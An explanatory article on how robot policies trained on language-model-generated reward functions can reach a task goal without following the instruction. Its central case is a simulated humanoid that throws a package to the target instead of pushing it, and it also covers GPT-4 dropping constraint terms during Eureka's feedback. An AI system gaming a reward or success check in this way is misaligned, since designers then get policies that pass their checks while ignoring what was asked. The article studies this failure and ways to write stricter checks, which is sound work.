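# When a robot reaches the goal but not as instructed: failures of automatically generated reward functions

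## Reward, task success and instruction: three different measures

Many robots now learn to move by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviour in a simulator, receives a numerical score for each step, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. The formula that produces the score is the reward function. Engineers usually wrote it by hand, and often still do. Since about 2023, language models have also written reward functions from task descriptions, and in some systems a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text, supplies the score directly. A reward function or score from either kind of model is a generated reward.

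A robot can earn a high generated reward and complete its task without doing what its instruction asked. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid instructed to walk towards a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Lee and colleagues trained the humanoid on a reward function generated by the language-model system Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). It learned to throw the package instead of pushing it, but the task counted as solved because the package reached the target. A human-written reward function did no better. The paper says in one place that the humanoid trained on it kicks or throws the package to the target, and in another that it reaches the package but never completes the delivery.

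### The basic terms

The *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including the joint angles, the robot's balance and the position of the package. The robot takes an *action*, such as a set of motor commands, and the state changes. A *policy*, π, is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a *trajectory*, τ, is the recorded sequence of states and actions in that episode.

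The *reward* rₜ is the score for step t. Adding up the rewards of a trajectory gives its *return*, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy, J(π), is the average return over the trajectories that the policy produces. Training searches for a policy with a high J(π).

The discount can make the return depend heavily on when the package arrives. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a single 1 on arrival. A policy that delivers the package at step 50 has a return of about 0.61, while one that needs 200 steps has a return of about 0.13, regardless of how the package travelled.

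That single 1 is a *sparse* reward, which is zero almost everywhere and changes only on success or failure. Sparse rewards are easy to state but hard to learn from because, as *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) notes, they give the learner so little feedback. A robot that never happens to reach the target gets no signal that it should. A *dense* reward gives partial credit along the way. Ma and colleagues print one that Eureka wrote for a robot hand turning an object. It adds a term for how closely the object's orientation matches the goal (weight 0.5) to a term for how near the fingertips are (weight 0.3), and subtracts a penalty term for spin (weight 0.2). Somebody, or some model, had to choose each of those terms and weights.

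The *success check* is the benchmark's separate yes-or-no test of whether the robot reached the task goal, for example whether the object lies within some tolerance of the target. The *success rate* is the share of test episodes that pass this check.

### What reward hacking means

Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend. To make this precise, one needs two reward functions: the true one, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what training actually uses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the proxy and J₂ its value under the true reward. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

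J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, it reverses one of the owner's rankings. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2.

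One might hope that a careful designer could stay on the safe side of this line. Skalse and colleagues prove that the hope is mostly empty. Over the set of all stationary policies (those whose choices depend only on the current state), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same value. The argument is easiest to follow when a policy may also toss a coin at the start of an episode:

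1. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant across policies, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let a biased coin choose between the best and the worst policy, with probability λ of the best. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily under both functions.
3. Any other policy therefore ties with the mixture at some λ = α under the first function and at some λ = β under the second.
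4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy under one function and loses to it under the other. The pair is then hackable after all.
5. So α equals β for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies alike.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the result. It covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to produce. And a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy is good or bad. If nearly every proxy is hackable, knowing that a particular robot's proxy is hackable is of little use, and one has to look at what the robot does.

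Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the definition too restrictive and offer another, which starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true return than the base policy had. In their traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people drive. This definition fits cases where a sensible policy exists before training starts, but it fits the humanoid less well. Throwing the package would count as hacking if the base policy were that of a robot that already pushes competently, but not if it were that of an untrained robot that falls over, because throwing would be an improvement.

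Both definitions also leave open what the true reward is. If it depends only on the package reaching the target, throwing the package is a good solution. If it covers the whole instruction, including the contact and the pushing, a robot that throws the package earns its reward through behaviour the designer did not intend.

### Three measures of one policy

It helps, then, to keep three quantities apart for any trained policy.

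Training optimizes the *return under the generated reward*. This number is meaningful only relative to its own reward function, since multiplying every reward by ten makes the return ten times larger without changing how the robot moves. The *success rate* comes from the benchmark, so it can be used to compare policies trained on different rewards. *Instruction alignment* is how closely the whole behaviour, including how the robot acts, matches the instruction and the intention behind it. No simulator variable measures this directly, so Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model rate videos of the robot. At one early stage of the package task, they found a success rate of 1.0 but an alignment score of 0.30.

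Other robot research also shows that a robot can complete a task without following the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. It kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different, equally valid target. Completion rates were 69.5% to 95.3% for the original target and 0.0% to 11.5% for the newly instructed one. Such a policy appears to follow instructions as long as they name the object it would have gone for anyway. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) gave robots requests such as picking up a hot pan, where the place to grasp matters. Adding the grasp location to the success check nearly halved the success rates of all the policies. Both studies show how much a success rate depends on what its check includes, but neither is about generated rewards, so they cannot show how often such rewards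 go wrong.

With three measures, familiar outcomes get distinct descriptions. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Return under generated reward | Task goal | Instruction | Outcome | With the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Missed | Broken | Ordinary reward hacking | The humanoid stands touching the box and collects reward for contact |
| High | Reached | Broken | Misaligned success | The humanoid throws the box to the target |
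| Low | Missed | Not carried out | Failure to learn | The humanoid falls over on the way |
| High | Reached | Followed | Intended behaviour | The humanoid walks behind the box and pushes it there |

Misaligned success is still reward hacking in the broad sense if the designer meant the instruction as written. It deserves its own name because the return and the success rate are both high, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. The same comparison does expose ordinary reward hacking, in which the return climbs while the success rate stays low.

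The table leaves out some combinations. For example, a policy might follow the instruction and reach the goal but earn a low return. The reward function would then be undervaluing good behaviour, and training would tend to move the policy away from that behaviour. The table's entries also simplify what they describe. A humanoid that pushes the box with its torso has kept contact and pushed, but whether it has broken the instruction depends on how narrowly "push" is interpreted.

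### The design problem

Writing a reward function is itself an optimisation problem, and its formal version is older than language models. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the reward, which drives learning, from *fitness*, an outside observer's score for the resulting behaviour. The best reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness, and it may differ from the fitness function.

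In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated creature on a small grid gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and many outperformed every reward based on fitness alone. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry and not thirsty (−0.01). A reward function that departs from the designer's goal is therefore not necessarily bad, and designers of dense rewards depart from it deliberately. A reward function should be judged by the behaviour it produces, so the judgement depends on how one scores that behaviour.

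Lee and colleagues put the instruction into that score. Let I be the instruction, E the environment, and L the learning algorithm, which takes an environment and a reward function R and returns a trained policy, L(E, R). Let S be a function that scores how well a policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The problem is to find

R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I),

that is, a reward function whose trained policy scores highest against the instruction.

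Ma and colleagues set up Eureka's problem in almost the same way. Their language model receives a text description of the task and must write reward code R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training on R produces and F is the fitness function. The important difference is that the description is used to write R but does not appear in F. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in their tests, F is the binary success check, so its average is the success rate.

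Replacing S by the success rate in this way creates a gap between solving the task and following the instruction. Suppose there are three policies for the package. One stands still, one always throws the box to the target, and one always pushes it there. The instruction ranks pushing above throwing and throwing above standing still. The success rate is 1 for pushing and throwing and 0 for standing still. Skalse and colleagues would call it a *simplification* of the true measure, since it turns a difference into a tie but reverses no ranking. Because of the tie, a search can return the throwing policy. If pushing is harder to learn and the pushing policy reaches the target in only nine episodes out of ten, the success rate ranks throwing higher, 1.0 to 0.9, and a search that picks its reward function by success rate will pick the one that taught the robot to throw.

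For some tasks the substitution does little harm. If the whole instruction is to turn a cup by 180 degrees, checking the cup's final angle covers most of what it asks for. The substitution causes problems when the instruction also specifies how to do the task. Using S instead is difficult too, because Lee and colleagues take it as given, but in practice somebody has to supply it, and a human rater or a vision-language model watching videos can misjudge what the robot did.

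## How language models write and select reward functions for robots

Eureka, which produced the reward function behind the thrown package, treats reward design as a search. A language model writes many reward functions, a simulator trains a robot on each one, and a program keeps the function whose robot scores best. Ma and colleagues built Eureka on GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 is now old, but later work has kept much of this procedure.

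### One round of the search

1. Ma and colleagues give GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe, such as joint angles and object positions. They leave out any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains one policy on each function that runs without errors.
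4. The program scores every trained policy with the fitness function F and keeps the reward function with the highest score.
5. The program sends the winning code back to GPT-4 with statistics from its training run, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised functions.

After five rounds, the search returns the function with the highest fitness from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, generating up to 400 reward functions, and trained a separate policy on most of them. Watching videos of that many policies for each of 29 tasks would be impractical, so a search on this scale needs a score that a program can compute.

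Most of the generated functions that Ma and colleagues print are sums of separate terms. In one task, two robot hands have to push blocks to target positions, and Eureka's reward for each step is

r = 0.25 (e^(−0.5 d₁) + e^(−0.5 d₂)) + 0.25 (e^(−0.1 h₁) + e^(−0.1 h₂)).

d₁ and d₂ are the block's distances from the left and right targets, and h₁ and h₂ are its distances from the left and right hands. Each exponential is 1 when the distance is zero and shrinks as the distance grows. The numbers 0.5 and 0.1, which the code calls temperatures, set how fast it shrinks. All four terms depend only on where things are, not on whether a hand is pushing.

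The prompt also limits the reward function to variables that already exist in the environment code. If that code has no variable for contact force, the model cannot write a term that penalises hard contact, even if the instruction asks the robot to be gentle. At best, it can approximate gentleness with another variable, such as the object's speed.

### The fitness function and the feedback

F measures different things for different tasks. For a humanoid told to run as fast as possible, F is the distance gained per step. For a robot arm told to open a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved past a threshold and 0 otherwise. The search can query F any number of times, but the language model does not receive F's code.

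Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a fitness function that people can easily define. They give "running in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to specify mathematically. For a task like that, users have to guide the search another way or accept a fitness function that covers only part of the task.

Fitness alone would tell the model how well a reward function worked but not why. Eureka therefore requires each function to return its terms separately. The program records each term's value at ten points during training, along with the fitness and the average episode length, and adds the maximum, mean and minimum of each series. Ma and colleagues call the resulting text *reward reflection*. It comes with fixed advice:

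- If success rates stay near zero, rewrite the whole function.
- If a term's value hardly changes, rescale it, rewrite it or discard it.
- If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

In one run with the humanoid, the velocity term rose from 1.05 to 204.21 during training, while the posture term stayed at about 3.27. GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little effect on learning. It rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the best fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. In the previous revision, it had discarded a tracking term whose values were all zero.

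The feedback helps the search raise F. When Ma and colleagues sent back only the fitness values, Eureka's average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. But the advice about flat terms allows the model to delete a requirement that the robot is already meeting. The posture term was the exponential of torso height, so a steady 3.27 means that the torso stayed about 1.2 metres above the ground, and the term may have been flat because the robot was already upright. A term that enforces a manner of moving will often look like this once the robot complies, and the numbers alone do not show whether the robot is meeting the requirement or training cannot affect it.

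### What the 2023 results measured

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed expert human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% comes from nine out of nine tasks in one suite and 15 out of 20 in the other. It includes tasks on which Eureka only matched the human reward, so "outperformed" slightly overstates the result.

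The normalised score compares three policies, each trained on a different reward:

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|.

Each word stands for the fitness achieved by training on that reward, and the sparse reward is F itself. One cabinet-opening reward reached 11.98 on this scale. To keep such outliers from dominating the average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3.

The result was impressive for its time, especially because the training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues retrained the winning functions five times, which guards against a single lucky run. But the fitness function F both selected the reward functions and graded them, so if F ignored how the robot reached the goal, retraining would not reveal the problem.

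### When people commented on the behaviour instead

Ma and colleagues knew that F "may not fully align with human intent", and they tried a version of Eureka without it. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward function for the running humanoid, and a person then watched the trained robot and commented in everyday language. These comments replaced the automatic statistics.

With the first policy, the robot moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, and GPT-4 added reward terms for alternating legs, keeping a foot on the ground and holding the torso upright. With the next policy, the robot alternated its legs but kept its torso so low that the person called it a duck walk. GPT-4 then added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height, after which the robot hopped forward on one foot.

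GPT-4 labelled one term as a reward for alternating leg movements, but the code only measures the absolute difference between two joint positions at a single moment. A robot can therefore earn the reward by holding one lopsided pose, without alternating its legs. A person watching the video can see the hopping, but someone reading only the label would not know about it.

When GPT-4 rewrote the function to discourage hopping, it also dropped the low-torso penalty and the height reward. The person noticed that the penalty was missing and asked for it back. GPT-4 restored the penalty but not the height reward.

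Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research two videos in random order, one of the resulting policy and one of the policy from the best automatically selected reward. The policy from the automatically selected reward was faster, with a forward velocity of 7.53 against 5.58, but 15 of the 20 students preferred the slower one. If the students had chosen at random, at least 15 would have picked the slower policy about 2% of the time.

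The students' votes are decent evidence that the policy with the higher fitness need not be the one people want. They are weaker evidence about following instructions, because the students said which behaviour they preferred, not which one better matched the task description. That description was to make the humanoid run as fast as possible, which favours the faster policy if read literally. The students also compared only two policies, so their votes cannot establish how often people's preferences differ from the fitness ranking.

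### Fixed terms or free code

Eureka lets the model write any formula it likes. A slightly earlier system, which Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, describe, gives it much less freedom. Engineers write a set of reward terms in advance, and the model chooses among them and fills in their numbers. The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

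Each rᵢ is a *residual*, a quantity that is zero when the robot exactly meets the term's target. If the robot should raise its body to height ψ, the residual is the body's current height minus ψ. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a non-negative penalty, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that penalty counts.

The translation has two stages. One language model expands the user's request into a description of the motion by completing a template, and another turns the description into calls that set the weights and targets. Without this description, a request to open a drawer often produced a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand near the handle.

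Yu and colleagues use model predictive control instead of training a policy on the reward function. A planner finds a short sequence of actions that scores well, the robot starts on it, and the planner plans again from the new state. A user can therefore watch the motion as it forms and correct it immediately. In one demonstration, a user got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four successive instructions. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a method that called ready-made movement skills.

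Fixed terms make it easier to see what the system can reward. If the library has no term for contact force, rewording the request will not add one. Yu and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility in return for stability, and they note that a task such as "walk gracefully" is hard to describe in language.

In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) returned to free-form code but kept a person involved. Their prompt contains the instruction, a compact description of the environment as Python classes, and some useful functions. In some experiments it also includes an expert's reward function for a similar task. The model writes a dense reward that can change as the task progresses, for instance by rewarding the robot first for approaching an object, then for grasping it, then for lifting it. Running the code and returning any error messages to the model cut the rate of faulty code from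 10% to nearly zero.

On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards in success rate and learning speed. These metrics measure only whether and how quickly the robot reaches the goal. On the door-opening task, a generated reward led to faster learning than the expert's. Xie and colleagues explain that it left out the final stage, stabilising the door, and that the robot finished the task "in a slightly different manner". A learning curve for success rate can't show whether this is an improvement, because that depends on whether the user cared about a stable door.

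In Xie and colleagues' system, the user can watch videos of the robot after each round of training and comment on them, and the comments go into the next prompt. In one test, the instruction was to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down. The instruction did not specify an orientation, and the robot lay down the wrong way up. The user added that the torso should be the other way up, and the model wrote a new reward function that produced the intended pose. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% for reward functions that started from an expert example, though weaker initial functions improved less.

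Xie and colleagues wrote the comments in these experiments themselves, looking only at the videos and learning curves. This reasonably tests whether the method can work, but ordinary users may write vaguer comments or miss more. The method also needs someone to watch after every round, which is feasible for one or two policies but not for Eureka's 16 at a time.

### Where the success criterion enters

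The description of a task and the code that checks for success often come from different people. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that the two can differ or even contradict each other. In their example, a user asks for a humanoid to stand up, and an expert's check returns 1 when the torso is above a certain height. A jumping humanoid might also pass that check.

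Their remedy is a separate language model that reads the user's description, the success code and the environment code before the search begins. It rewrites the description to fit a template covering the objects, the starting conditions, the goal states and what may happen after the robot reaches the goal. If no success code exists, it writes some, using another task in the same environment as an example. The language model that writes the reward functions receives the rewritten description but not the success code.

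The full system beat Eureka on 9 of 20 two-handed tasks, matched it on 5 and did slightly worse on 6. It also included a table recording how often each state variable had appeared in earlier rewards and how much success had followed, so the rewriting alone does not explain these results. In a separate test on four tasks, Heng and colleagues found that the rewriting alone raised the success rate only marginally. A better description could have made the robots follow their instructions more closely without changing that rate, so the test provides little evidence about instruction alignment.

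A reward-design system can use the success criterion, F, in the prompt, in the reward code and in the selection of candidates. In the prompt, F influences what the model writes. Heng and colleagues include it in the rewritten description. Eureka doesn't show the model the code for F, but every revision prompt includes F's values and advice to start over if success stays near zero.

In the reward code, the criterion is usually a *terminal bonus*, an extra reward for reaching the goal. The human-written reward for the block-pushing task has an input called a reach-goal bonus, but the line that computes the final reward does not use it. A language model can write such a bonus by comparing the object's position with the target. During training, the bonus rewards any way of reaching the goal, whether or not it fits the instruction.

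Selection, by contrast, happens only after training. It does not change what any policy has learned, but it determines which reward function is kept, so better wording in the prompt may not be enough. Even if someone stresses the word "push" and removes every bonus from the code, the search can still end up with the throwing policy from the earlier example. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka and the system from Heng and colleagues both select by success.

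### Why a push and a throw can look the same

Two of Eureka's 16 candidates can have the same success rate even if one teaches the humanoid to push the package and the other teaches it to throw the package, as in the earlier example. A small difference in their success rates may also be due to chance, because each candidate gets only one training run during the search.

Training statistics may not distinguish a policy that pushes the block from one that throws it. Suppose that, under the block-pushing reward described earlier, one policy keeps both hands on the block for a whole episode, while another throws the block and leaves its hands half a metre away for the second half. If we treat a hand on the block as being at distance zero, each hand term averages 1.00 for the first policy. For the second, it falls to e^(−0.05), or about 0.95, after the throw and averages 0.98 over the episode.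 The thrown block also reaches the target area sooner, which raises the average of the target terms, so throwing looks like slightly more efficient pushing in these statistics.

A term for contact would help only if the model has written one and the averages keep the relevant difference. If the humanoid was in contact with the package during 40% of an episode, it could have pushed the package steadily and then stood back, or held it for a while and then thrown it. Averaging over the episode removes the order of events, which is what distinguishes the two.

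The model also cannot compare the candidates, because Eureka sends back only the winner's code and statistics. If the throwing policy beats a pushing policy by one percentage point, GPT-4 receives no information about the pushing policy. It then revises the reward that produced the throw to try to increase the fitness score further.

The task description remains available in every round, so the model may keep writing reward terms for contact or posture because the wording suggests them. However, the numerical feedback does not reliably show when those terms have failed. Ma and colleagues suggested giving videos of the robot to a vision-language model, which could comment as a human observer would. Some later loops do this, and others replace the fitness metric with preferences between behaviours.

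## What a success check leaves out of an instruction

A search that selects reward functions by success rate cannot tell apart two behaviors that both pass the success check. For the package task, the check existed before the instruction. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) included the task among 27 for a simulated humanoid and gave its objective as "Move a box to a randomly initialized target position." Lee and colleagues needed a more detailed instruction, so they wrote one. Their full version asks the humanoid to walk steadily to the box from a stable stance, place both hands behind it with firm contact, and push it smoothly while regulating the force and keeping its balance. Throwing the box to the target meets the original objective but violates most of what Lee and colleagues added.

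### What an instruction can contain

Their instruction mixes several kinds of content, and most instructions to a robot contain at least some of them:

- The *end state* is where things should be when the robot has finished, such as the box at the target.
- The *order of steps* is what has to happen before what. The humanoid should get behind the box before it starts pushing.
- The *manner* is how the robot should act, for example with both hands, smoothly or gently.
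- *Things to avoid* are outcomes that would spoil the task at any point, such as losing balance.
- *Unstated norms* are requirements so obvious that nobody writes them down. The humanoid should not crush the package or push it into a bystander.

These categories can overlap. "Maintain contact" describes a manner of pushing, but one could also read it as a ban on letting go. The categories are still useful because a program needs different information to test each one.

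In the code that Lee and colleagues print, the package check returns true if the horizontal distance between the box and the target is less than 0.1 m. It ignores the box's height and speed and everything about the robot. The episode ends the first time the check returns true, so the box does not have to stay at the target. A box that flies over the centre of the target at 3 m/s is within 0.1 m of it horizontally for about 0.07 seconds, or about three control steps at the benchmark's rate of 50 per second. The check has to return true at only one of those steps, so the episode ends before the box has landed. Throwing is also quite practical in this task, because the box measures 0.8 m on each side but weighs only about 2.6 kg, and the target is roughly 1.5 to 2.5 m away.

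The same check can fail a robot that follows the instruction more closely. In one episode that Lee and colleagues analysed with a vision-language model, the humanoid leaned on the box, pushed it towards the target, slowed down and held it almost still near the target. The check never returned true, so the episode scored zero, the same as if the humanoid had not moved.

PlugCharger, a task from the tabletop benchmark ManiSkill, has a similar check. A robot arm must pick up a charger and insert it into a receptacle, and it succeeds if the charger is within 5 mm and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal pose. The omissions matter less here because the code gives the plug only half a millimetre of clearance, so an arm that threw the charger would almost never get it into the receptacle. The arm therefore has to follow much of the procedure that the check leaves out, although a violent insertion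 can still pass the check as well as a careful one.

| Content | Package check | PlugCharger check |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Horizontal position of the box, for a single step | Position and angle of the charger |
| Order of steps | Not tested | Not tested, but inserting the charger practically requires picking it up |
| Manner | Not tested | Not tested (the instruction specifies little) |
| Things to avoid | Not tested, though a separate rule ends the episode if the humanoid collapses | Not tested (the instruction names none) |
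| Unstated norms | Not tested | Not tested |

Binary success checks remain common. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026), for example, introduced nine simulated humanoid tasks, each with a binary success condition. The package check leaves out so much of the instruction because it uses only two coordinates of the box at one moment, not because its answer is binary. A binary check could depend on the whole episode.

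### Why more optimisation does not help

The consequence for training and selection follows in a few steps:

1. A final-state check computes its answer from certain variables at the end of the episode.
2. Two trajectories that end with the same values of those variables therefore get the same answer, whatever happened earlier.
3. The instruction can rank one of these trajectories above the other. A push and a throw can both bring the box within 0.1 m of the target, and the instruction asks for the push.
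4. The success rate only averages these answers, so the always-pushing and always-throwing policies from the earlier example tie at 1.
5. A procedure that compares policies only by success rate has no basis for preferring the one that pushes. Training for longer, generating more reward functions or running more test episodes leaves the two rates equal.

A success check rewards the push and the throw equally. Chance, ease of learning or discounting may lead the robot to learn the throw, but adding a reward term for hand contact may make it learn the push instead.

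A final-state check loses little of the instruction for PlugCharger and a lot for the package. The loss depends on how many of the behaviours that pass the check also break the instruction, and on how easily training finds those behaviours. Neither can be determined from the check's code.

### Writing a stricter check

For the package, a better check would help a great deal. Requiring the box to be at rest would exclude a box that flies over the target, although a thrown box that slides to a stop there would still pass. Capping the box's speed at 0.5 m/s for the whole episode would rule out any throw that covers 1.5 m. Requiring both hands on the rear face whenever the box moves would also exclude kicking it and pushing it with the torso. Lee and colleagues' system added a condition much like this last one to the reward after the humanoid leaned its torso against the box.

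HumanoidBench itself contains tasks that specify manner and order. In the window task, the humanoid must move a wiping tool up and down at 0.5 m/s. In the spoon task, it must move a spoon in a circle with a radius of 6 cm inside a pot, and the spoon's target position changes at every step. In the bookshelf task, it must move five objects in a given order, and the task moves on to the next object only when the current one is within 0.15 m of its destination. Sferrazza and colleagues could evidently compute such requirements but did not want them for the package task.

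Like reward code, a stricter check can use only the variables available to it, and whether contact is firm depends on force. The HumanoidBench simulator has 448 touch sensors across the robot's body that measure contact forces, but its standard tasks do not give these readings to the policy. Lee and colleagues give their language model environment code that lists the positions and velocities of the hands but no contact forces. A check built from those variables has to treat closeness as contact, so a hand hovering a centimetre from the box may pass.

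Requirements about order also need memory. The final positions of the box and hands do not reveal whether the hands left the box halfway. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe one way to supply that memory. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving from one stage to another and a reward attached to each move. For the package it could work like this:

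1. The machine starts in stage A and moves to stage B when the humanoid is standing behind the box.
2. It moves from B to C when both hands are on the box.
3. If the box moves during A or B, or moves during C while either hand is off it, the machine enters a failure stage and stays there.
4. If the box reaches the target during C, the episode passes.

A humanoid that throws the box may reach C, but the reward machine enters the failure stage when the box leaves the robot's hands, so reaching C no longer counts. Reward machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions, which covers most of what people mean by doing things in the right order. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) notes that many tasks are naturally described as a series of subtasks, and suggests that tasks whose reward depends on history may be more the norm than the exception.

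The rules still have to tolerate imperfect measurements. If one hand bounces off the box for a fiftieth of a second, the machine above fails a good push. A designer can allow gaps of up to, say, a fifth of a second, but then a humanoid could push the box with a rapid series of slaps. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a related limitation. Classical reward machines output fixed numbers, so they cannot represent rewards that are themselves noisy, and the paper proposes a version that can.

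Style is harder to specify. "Smoothly" could become a limit on the box's acceleration, and "steadily" a limit on how much the torso sways, but any particular limit will pass some jerky pushes and fail some that a person would accept. Unstated norms are harder still, because nobody has a list of them. In the study described earlier, the designers could add grasp locations to the success check because they knew in advance which part of a hot pan matters. With the package, a designer might forbid throwing and then find that the humanoid pushes the box over its own foot. A rule about feet would fix that, but someone first has to anticipate the problem or see it happen.

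A strict check can also hinder the search. If none of the early policies pass the full check, they all score zero, and the scores again can't be used to rank them. Partial credit would make the scores useful again, but someone would have to decide how much a two-handed push that misses the target is worth compared with a throw that hits it. Designers can avoid some of these problems by using the extra measurements only to grade finished policies.

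### What a reward function cannot express

There are limits to what a numerical reward can capture, and if a robot throws a package that it should have pushed, one might suspect that "push it gently" is beyond them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies such limits for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

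"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" lets a designer define a task in one of three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A reward function expresses the task if the returns it produces are consistent with that set or ranking. The paper proves that, for each of the three ways, some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. In one example, an agent moves on a grid, its state is its position, and the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever that is. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others, because the agent's position does not record which way it has been going.

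A second example from Abel and colleagues has the logical structure of "exactly one of the two". In a robot version, the robot has to move two boxes and should use a different hand for each, but it does not matter which hand moves which box. Suppose moving the first box earns a reward of a₁ with the left hand and a₂ with the right, and moving the second earns b₁ and b₂. The two acceptable policies then earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, and the two unacceptable ones earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Both pairs add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

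The impossibility disappears if the state also records which hand moved the first box, because the reward for the second box can then depend on which hand was used. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore describes the results as restrictions on rewards that are Markov with respect to a given state space. A reward machine adds memory to the state, and the bookshelf task does the same by including the index of the next object in the robot's observations.

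A reward function can express the instruction to push the package with both hands, because whether the package is moving and whether both hands are on it are facts about the current state, provided that the simulator records them. Suppose the reward is 1 when the package arrives, minus 0.01 for every step on which it moves without both hands on it. Without discounting, a full push earns 1, a throw with 30 steps in the air earns 0.7, and standing still earns 0, which matches the order of preference implied by the instruction. This reward needs no extra memory because the return adds up the penalties as they occur, whereas a check applied to the final state would need a stored record of the violation. The rewards that led to the throw could therefore have expressed the instruction, but they did not.

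Other parts of an instruction may also be impossible to express as a Markovian reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples but no general condition that separates expressible tasks from inexpressible ones. Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in environments with about four states and three actions, and found that some were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. Because people do not choose instructions at random, these results are weak evidence of how often a real instruction would be inexpressible.

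More encouragingly, Abel and colleagues show that for any finite environment and any task in one of their three forms, an algorithm can find a suitable reward function, or determine that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the algorithm needs the set of acceptable policies, or the ranking, as input. For a humanoid with 61 continuous control values at every step, nobody can write that input down, and a sentence such as "push it smoothly" does not supply it. For the package, then, the main difficulty is turning the sentence into a description of acceptable behaviour.

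### When a language model writes the check

Language models can now do some of this work. *SEES* (2026) describes a system that finds the kitchen subtasks a robot fails most often and trains the robot on them in simulation. For each subtask, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol receives the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and the documentation for the simulator's query functions. It then writes a function that returns true when the subtask is complete. The robot gets a reward of 1 once this function has returned true for three consecutive steps, and no reward otherwise.

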